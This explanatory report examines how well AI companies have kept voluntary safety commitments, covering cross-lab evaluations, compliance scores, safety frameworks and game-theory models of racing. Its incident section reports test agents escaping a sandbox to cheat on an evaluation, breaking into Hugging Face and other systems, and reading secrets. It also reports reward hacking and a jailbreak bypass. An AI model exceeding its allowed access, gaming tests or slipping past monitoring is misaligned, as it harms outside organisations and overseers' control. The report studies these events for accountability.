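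Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, reported wrongdoing, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm, among other things (Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*). It found that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, meaning o3 behaved more as its developers intended. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more vulnerable to simulated misuse. Anthropic had little to gain from publishing a result that favored a rival, which makes the finding about o3 easier to believe.

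In OpenAI's tests for hallucination (inventing false facts), the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements.

Which model is safer depends on the use. Suppose one model declines 70 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of the rest wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 40 wrong. A nurse checking a dose would be better off with the first. Someone who can easily check every answer might prefer the second, because it gives 60 correct answers instead of 20. A single hallucination score would not show this trade-off between fewer wrong answers and more correct ones.

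The exercise had several limits. All six models were already on the market, so no result could have stopped a release. Each company used its own tests and had probably improved its models against similar tests, which makes a direct ranking unfair. Because some filters were relaxed, the results also did not show how often an ordinary customer would see the same behaviour.

The results are also out of date, because both companies have since released several generations of models. The tests remain useful mainly for showing that two rivals can test each other's models and publish unflattering results. The companies did this even though Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over breaches of its terms of service, as SQ Magazine noted.

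### A second round that seems not to have happened

Early in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a more formal arrangement. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, summarising a report by The Information, describes a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

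Accounts from September 2026 disagree about what happened to the proposed cross-testing deal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described ongoing negotiations. Two days later Ehsan, relying on a summary of the same reporting, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. No signed agreement or test results appear to have been published by early December, so the further testing has probably not taken place.

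Ehsan suggests some reasons such a deal is difficult. A tester learns where a rival's safeguards fail, and could use the answers it collects for distillation. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to deal with that. Liability is a harder problem. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a dangerous flaw and OpenAI sold the model anyway, a later victim could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who had proposed a similar scheme, said the liability in such a case "would be enormous".

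That prospect might discourage a company from inviting tests, but it would also put pressure on the company to act on the results, because ignoring a documented warning is much riskier than ignoring a private suggestion. The draft terms would have lost part of this advantage by excluding unreleased models, since a warning is most useful before customers have the product.

Some cooperation continued without the deal. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He did not name any specific test or promise, and the other two companies did not immediately comment.

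### The cryptography findings

The joint statement of 5 December 2026 concerns cryptographic weaknesses that researchers found while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, and simply publishing them could do harm. The companies judged that the public faced no immediate threat. According to Anthropic, they reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. OpenAI published the same statement on its own site.

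Besides restricting access to the findings, the companies said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and to finish critical systems earlier. This newer kind of encryption is designed to withstand quantum computers and uses different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies had previously expected the move to take several more years.

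The encryption migration is the easiest promise to check because it has a date and outsiders can see which encryption a company's public servers offer, though not what the company uses internally. Outsiders can't easily check who has access to the findings or how well the new safeguards work.

The companies did not promise to stop looking for such weaknesses, or announce a pause in developing the models that made the discoveries. They defended the research on the grounds that finding a flaw early gives defenders time to act, and that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attempts to break it. They could not make promises for other developers, and they acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States also do research. If another developer finds the same weaknesses and publishes them, the companies' restraint will only have given organisations some time to change their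 encryption.

Both companies showed restraint by not publishing their discoveries, which could have won them a great deal of attention. They still gave up much less than they would have by withholding a profitable model. Each company made its discovery separately and reported it to the same government, so each might have kept quiet regardless of what the other did.

### When a rival's finding changed a decision

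The clearest case of one developer's finding affecting another's model came in June 2026, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5. Dario Amodei argued to officials that the bypass was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards as a whole. The Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing Fable 5, and the underlying model Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its model.

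Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum and had signed its sharing agreement, which covers this kind of flaw. But the agreement has no procedure for deciding how serious a flaw is or what the developer must do about it. When Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious this flaw was, the government decided what the developer had to do.

Anthropic later restored Fable 5 worldwide and proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating jailbreaks. It drafted the scale with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for helping trusted security specialists find and fix vulnerabilities. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. A jailbreak that let a model discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but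 it would score 0 today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

The Frontier Model Forum then published version 1.0 of its own rating system, which uses four very similar measures, and invited comments until 21 December 2026. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents the system as a way to compare jailbreaks and decide which to fix first, but does not tie any rating to a required response, such as suspending a model. Two companies could therefore agree that a jailbreak belongs in the highest category and still disagree about whether to keep selling the model.

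The cooperative work has a weaker record of changing decisions. The Forum's reports, the tests the fund paid for, and the 2025 exercise have all spread knowledge, and Anthropic improved its testing tools after the exercise. The sharing agreement has probably led companies to strengthen their safeguards, but the only evidence is the Forum's own general statements. Work against distillation may lead companies to block particular users, which is a decision about who can use a model rather than whether it is safe to release. The cryptography findings did change what the companies disclosed and, if the new safeguards work, what their models will help with.

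No company is known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of a rival's warning given through these activities. The Forum's private records may contain such a case. If so, the company could publish it after fixing the flaw, which would be better evidence that sharing works than another announcement of its success.

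## How far the companies have kept their promises

A company can keep a promise without changing what it does, for example if it promises to test its models when it is already testing them. Most of the published evidence is about whether companies kept their promises rather than whether the promises changed what they did, and it relies heavily on what the companies choose to disclose.

### Scoring the White House commitments

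*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight loosely worded White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording, and scores companies on them. For example, the commitment on reporting vulnerabilities became two indicators, and the one on public reporting became seven.

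The researchers looked for documents that the sixteen signatories had themselves published by 31 December 2024. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count. A company earned one point for each of the 30 indicators that its documents showed it had met, and no point if the documents fell short or the search found none. Its overall score is its share of the 30 points. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

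The average score was 52% in the August 2025 preprint, the version used here, and in the abstract of the paper published that October. Other versions give 53% or 54%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the highest score, 83%, or 25 points out of 30. Google scored 80%, and Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. IBM scored 53%, and the remaining nine companies scored no higher. Apple had the lowest score, 13%, or four points, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

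The companies scored highest on watermarks and other ways of recognising AI-generated content, averaging 92%. But many got those points automatically because they make no models that produce sound or images. The seven that do make such models averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. The average for helping outsiders find and report vulnerabilities was only 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a poor explanation for these low scores, because a company that pays outsiders to find flaws has good reason to advertise the reward.

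The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

OpenAI's score for protecting weights shows how the method works. Wang and colleagues turned this commitment into three indicators:

- **Cybersecurity practices for model weights:** OpenAI had described a secure environment for its research, so it earned a point.
- **A programme to detect threats from insiders:** the researchers found no sufficient evidence of one, so OpenAI earned nothing.
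- **Access to the weights only for staff who need it:** OpenAI had described its access controls, so it earned another point.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two points out of three (67%) on this commitment, the highest score of any company. Anthropic was the only company to describe a programme against insider threats, so it must have lost its point on one of the other indicators.

If OpenAI had an excellent programme for catching insiders but kept it secret to avoid helping a thief, its score for weight security would still be 67%. Publishing a convincing description of a mediocre programme could have raised that score to 100% and its overall score from 83% to 87%.

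### What published documents leave out

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing the evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. The 17% score for weight security therefore measures disclosure at least as much as security, and some of the zeros went to companies that mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators by publishing something about its practices, so the need for secrecy is a poor reason to publish nothing.

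The method can also be too generous. All sixteen companies earned a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium set up by the US government's standards agency, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the consortium shared information about risks. They also gave a company credit for a constructive step even when it was doing something else that worked against that step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

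A yes-or-no indicator also doesn't show how well a company did the work. A year after the first commitments, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, found that most companies were technically meeting most of them, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, and OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models.

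Testing before release has the same problem, because a company that tests for a week would earn the same point for internal testing as one that tests for six months. According to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer, OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. One whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

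The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, kept a list of the frameworks and the signatories without one. By the deadline, four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) had joined the original sixteen. The table combines the version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from soon after the deadline with a later one.

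| Record on the promised framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft by about the deadline, final version later | xAI |
| Published late | Nvidia |
| Published a related document that METR did not count | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework on either list | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

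IBM summarised its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Neither document was the promised framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken the promise, including all three Chinese ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists the same twelve companies with frameworks as the table.

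Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Six other companies had not published one either, according to the latest counts, which date from late 2025.

The companies do worse when the promise is read more strictly. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fulfilled every part of it. Those ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the thresholds vague even at companies that had met the deadline.

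*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them low scores. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also found the wording too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would decide or tell whether it had kept its commitments. A company can therefore keep its promise to publish a framework even if the framework is too vague for anyone to hold the company to it.

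*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. By then, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, though for Anthropic it cites the company's own survey answer. It lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress, two years after the companies signed.

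### Late and missing test reports

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a report, called a system card or model card, that tells outsiders how it tested the model. In 2025 several of these reports came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

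OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card the following month.

These disputes are hard to settle because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting a model's test results. Google could argue that an experimental release did not yet call for a full report, and OpenAI could argue that a weaker model did not need one. Both readings are possible, but they defeat much of the purpose of reporting. People were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro during those weeks, and a warning in the model card would have reached them late.

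A report may also omit the information readers most need. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer in 2024 that outsiders did not know the results of the companies' adversarial tests, or even exactly what the companies were testing for.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices more broadly, including many that they never promised. The fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. (Existential safety means preparation for extreme risks from AI that could match or exceed human abilities.)

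The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from public sources and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

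| Company | Overall grade | Score | Signed in Seoul | Published framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
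| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes | No |

OpenAI, Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek received lower grades than in the previous edition, from December 2025, and only Meta received a higher one. Existential safety was the weakest area, with a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, a D for Google DeepMind and an F for the other six companies.

The grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The institute also campaigns on AI. Companies' grades depend partly on whether they answered its questionnaire and whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. A company could therefore keep all its promises and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relies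 mainly on public information. It says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

More important for the Seoul promise, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges in their frameworks to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

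Such changes do not by themselves break the Seoul promise. But its condition for holding back a model has no exception for competition, so a company would break the promise if it released a model above its own threshold because a rival was about to release one. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, believes companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the findings, which show that companies have given themselves more room to release a dangerous model but do not identify a release that broke the Seoul condition.

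### The election promises

The Munich accord on deceptive AI content in elections had grown from 20 signatories to 27 when the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed it a year later. The center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) covers three opportunities for companies to report what they had done: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and the center's own request in December.

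The researchers used each company's report to rate each of the accord's eight commitments as met, partly met, or showing no reported progress. They left out commitments that did not apply to a company. Arm, for example, designs processors and has no social media posts to moderate. They also combined each company's best ratings from the three occasions, which favoured the companies.

About 85% of the signatories answered the senator, but fewer than half sent an update for the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the center. Across the three occasions, the companies mentioned an average of 66% of their commitments, which is little evidence of how many they kept.

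Some answers were much more useful than others. Google reported a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, which outsiders can at least try to confirm. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts to manipulate the platform, but described no specific measures. The Brennan Center accepted all the companies' claims as true because the accord gave outsiders no right to check them and set no agreed measure of progress.

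The center also noted that there was no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024. This does not show that the accord worked, because a flood of convincing fakes may never have been likely, or the fakes may not have persuaded many voters. A better test would compare how quickly signatories and other platforms found and labelled the same fake video, but the companies did not agree to publish such data. In June 2026, the election-security group Verified Voting (2026) was still asking technology companies to commit to the accord for future elections.

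### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The test measured how well models find and exploit security flaws, and the agents were looking for information to help them cheat on it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

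Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also reached systems belonging to customers of other companies. OpenAI's staff had missed several chances to stop them. A team had seen agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on duty looked into the alarm and decided the test could continue.

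OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for getting round obstacles in ways it had not intended, which may have encouraged this behaviour. It paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of Astra.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them mainly to a mistake that left a testing partner's environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation. One realised that its target was real and stopped, while an older one also realised this but continued. Neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it had managed to contact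 by 30 July had noticed the incidents at the time.

A week later Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the companies had not been watching such tests as they happened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

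All three companies had promised at the White House and in Seoul to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. They were doing so when the incidents happened, so they were keeping this promise. But the White House fact sheet and the core Seoul procedure do not require a company to isolate a test from the internet, monitor it as it runs, or make someone responsible for stopping it. When officials and companies wrote those texts in 2023 and 2024, a model under test was much less able to do damage by itself. The commitments treat release as the main moment of danger, but by 2026 a model could attack an outside organisation before anyone had decided whether to release it.

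The incident also shows that a good score for security documents may mean little. OpenAI tied for the highest weight-security score in Wang and colleagues' study. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents read 956 stored secrets on its internal systems and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. This is different from stealing model weights, and it happened a year and a half after the study's cut-off. Still, few people who relied on OpenAI's published description of its access controls would have expected it.

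The companies have done somewhat better at keeping their promise to share information about risks. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then told organisations about intrusions they had not detected. It could probably have kept quiet about them for some time. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Even without the 2023 commitment, both companies could see that hiding such an incident would be risky, so it is unclear how much the promise influenced their decisions to disclose.

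In September, Amodei called the other incidents less severe than OpenAI's but urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators check whether it follows its safety practices. These evaluators are outsiders with lasting access close to that of an employee. Such an evaluator might have questioned the decision on 27 June to let OpenAI's test continue, a decision that readers of OpenAI's published framework could not have known about.

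### What the companies would have done anyway

The Seoul promise required little new from some companies. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted safety frameworks, and the Seoul text drew on them. These companies would probably have kept their frameworks without the promise, at least for a while, so their meeting the deadline is poor evidence that the promise changed anything.

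For the other companies, the timing gives better evidence that the promise had an effect. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that at least twelve companies have frameworks and that more than half of them announced theirs in 2025. Most of those were on METR's list soon after the February deadline. If the companies had acted independently, their frameworks would probably have appeared over a longer period. The promise therefore seems to have led several companies, perhaps including Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere, to publish a framework sooner than they otherwise would have.

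It is uncertain how much sooner companies published their safety frameworks because of the Seoul deadline. Large companies were also preparing for the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. If the Seoul deadline only moved publication forward by six months, its effect was real but small. The evidence shows that the documents exist, but it does not show that any company tested a model more thoroughly or held one back because of its Seoul promises.

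In the 2026 index, the seven Seoul signatories have an average score of 1.45, compared with 0.67 for Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two companies that never signed. But most of the difference comes from three signatories that already had frameworks before Seoul. Without them, the signatories' average falls to 0.80. Among the signatories, Mistral scores lower than both Alibaba and DeepSeek, and xAI scores lower than Alibaba.

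Nine companies are too few to prove much either way. Both non-signatories are Chinese and work under different laws and disclosure habits, which the institute tried to allow for by giving its experts a summary of Chinese rules. Signing in Seoul is also one of the 37 indicators, so it may raise a company's score directly. An outsider who knows only that a company signed can probably infer very little about its safety practices.

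The White House scores are even weaker evidence of the promises' effect, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed. Their automated search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. A company could therefore earn points for work it had finished before making the promise. OpenAI, for instance, had already used outside testers on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

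All sixteen companies made essentially the same eight commitments, so the commitments don't account for why their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, probably because companies with large safety teams and powerful models both join the Forum and publish more about their safety work, rather than because membership itself helps. Inflection AI, which did not belong to the Forum, made the commitments on the same day as OpenAI and Google but scored 37%, the same as Stability AI, which signed two months later.

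To encourage better evidence, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they have done on each item and whether the commitment changed what they did. It would be hard to take a company's word that it had, since every signatory would like to say so. A short statement on the day of signing would help more, if it listed the tests the company already ran, the number of people running them and the releases it had delayed. An outside evaluator could then return a year later and check what had changed.

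## Why competition can undo a voluntary promise

A company can want the whole industry to be careful and still benefit from cutting corners itself. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why, and what would have to change for companies to keep their promises.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to be careful, say by testing a new model for two more months, or to cut corners and release it sooner. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including money, reputation and the risk of an accident. Company A's result comes first in each pair.

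| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or cut corners. If B is careful, A gets 3 points by being careful too and 4 by cutting corners, because it then reaches customers first. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by cutting corners. A therefore gains one point by cutting corners whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

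Suppose both companies promise to be careful. If breaking the promise carries no penalty, the payoffs stay the same, and so does each company's best choice. Trust doesn't help either, because a company that is certain its rival will keep its promise gets 4 by breaking its own.

A penalty does change the payoffs. If an inspector catches a company cutting corners 25% of the time, a penalty of 4 lowers its payoff by 1 on average, which only cancels the gain. To deter the company, the penalty must exceed 4, the highest payoff a company can get in this game. With a 50% chance of detection, any penalty above 2 would be enough.

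Even a large penalty for breaking the pact won't deter a company that can leave without penalty, because it can resign before it reduces its safety work. A member facing a careless outsider gets a payoff of 1 by staying and 2 by leaving. Once it leaves, the remaining members face two careless rivals instead of one. Real pacts have this problem too, since some capable developers have never signed.

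### When being careful pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out a general condition for when a company should be careful. All three were at OpenAI at the time. Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will be careful. Call A's result *a* if both are careful, *b* if only A is careful, *c* if only A cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. A should be careful if:

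*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

The left side is what A can expect from being careful, and the right side is what it can expect from cutting corners. With the numbers above, the left side is 1 + 2*p* and the right side is 2 + 2*p*. The right side is always larger by 1, so A expects to do better by cutting corners, however much it trusts the other developer.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation. The table applies them to the game one at a time, with invented changes.

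| Factor | Change to the game | When A should be careful |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises, but the results stay the same | Never |
| Shared upside | Both careful: 3 becomes 5 | If *p* is above 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Careful alone: 1 becomes 2.5 | If *p* is below 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Cutting corners alone: 4 becomes 2.5 | If *p* is above 2/3 |
| Shared downside | Both cut corners: 2 becomes 0 | If *p* is below 1/2 |

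Trust starts to matter once a developer gains more from being careful alongside a careful rival than from cheating on it. If being careful together is worth 5, being careful is A's better choice as long as A thinks B is more likely than not to be careful.

Low exposure and shared downside alone give A a reason to be careful only if it expects B to be careless, because cutting corners against a careful rival still gives A the highest payoff. Adding a penalty works better. A penalty of 6 with a 25% chance of detection lowers both *c* and *d* by 1.5, to 2.5 and 0.5, and A should then be careful whatever it expects of B.

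Askell and colleagues argue, roughly, that drug companies, which like AI developers gain from being early, do not usually race to the bottom on safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge a model's safety and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A catastrophe could also cost more than the company responsible could pay.

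Cooperation is easier when companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose company A stays careful until it catches company B cheating, then cuts corners permanently. By cheating, B gains one point now but, if A notices, loses one point in every later round. If A always notices, B does better by staying careful as long as the chance of a further round is above 50% each time. If A notices only a quarter of the time, that chance has to be above 80%.

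So a promise can hold without a fine if companies can see what their rivals do and expect to compete for a long time. AI companies can't count on either condition. Their test results and security measures are mostly hidden, and Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

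Askell and colleagues treat care as a yes-or-no choice that rivals can recognise, but they acknowledge that real cases are less clear. A company may cut corners without meaning to, or two companies may disagree about whether one has broken an agreement. Such disagreements are likely under the Seoul commitments because each company sets its own thresholds.

### A race among several teams

The two-company game leaves out how far ahead each company is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this in a model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

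Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses its level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 1 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.8.

The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, or 80% in the example. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

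Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They consider three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. In the first case, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Five teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 therefore have a 60% chance of disaster. The table gives the results for all three cases when μ is 2.

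| Teams and enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity makes a disaster more likely because losing is worse for a team. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely too, but it can have the opposite effect when teams know only their own capability. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

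More surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities can make teams less safe. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the next team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 1 chooses total safety, but a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know how close the race is cannot reduce their safety in response to a narrow lead.

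This complicates safety pacts, because companies can hardly check on each other without learning about each other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. But in their model, the harmful information is about capability, not precautions. An outside evaluator could confirm that a company had completed its safety tests without telling rivals how strong its model was. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement only partly separates these two kinds of information, because it covers dangerous abilities, and information about those may reveal how advanced a model is.

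These results depend on the assumptions that there is one race with one winner and that a team can always go faster by being less safe. They also assume that no customer, court or regulator punishes a careless team, and that the teams cannot make binding agreements. When μ is high, skill counts for much more than skipping precautions, so the danger falls. When μ is close to zero, no team takes any precautions.

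The first company to build something doesn't always gain much. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that later entrants often do better, because they can learn from the leader's work and wait until the regulations are clearer. They also note that AI development may be a continuing contest to stay ahead, with no finish line. Either would weaken the pressure to rush. Safety work that also made a model more useful would weaken it too, because the company would lose less by doing it.

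The model is too optimistic because it allows only the winner to cause a disaster. The break-ins during tests in 2026 showed that an AI model can do damage before its developer has won.

The model is useful for showing that a race can be dangerous even when no team is reckless. Every team in it considers a disaster the worst possible result, yet most of the examples above end with a substantial chance of one. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure μ or enmity for real companies.

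### Companies that slowed down anyway

Some companies accept a disadvantage for safety on their own, although the simple game implies that none would. OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20% (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In August 2026, OpenAI also said it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was keeping its largest planned run of this kind on hold (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

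Anthropic has delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

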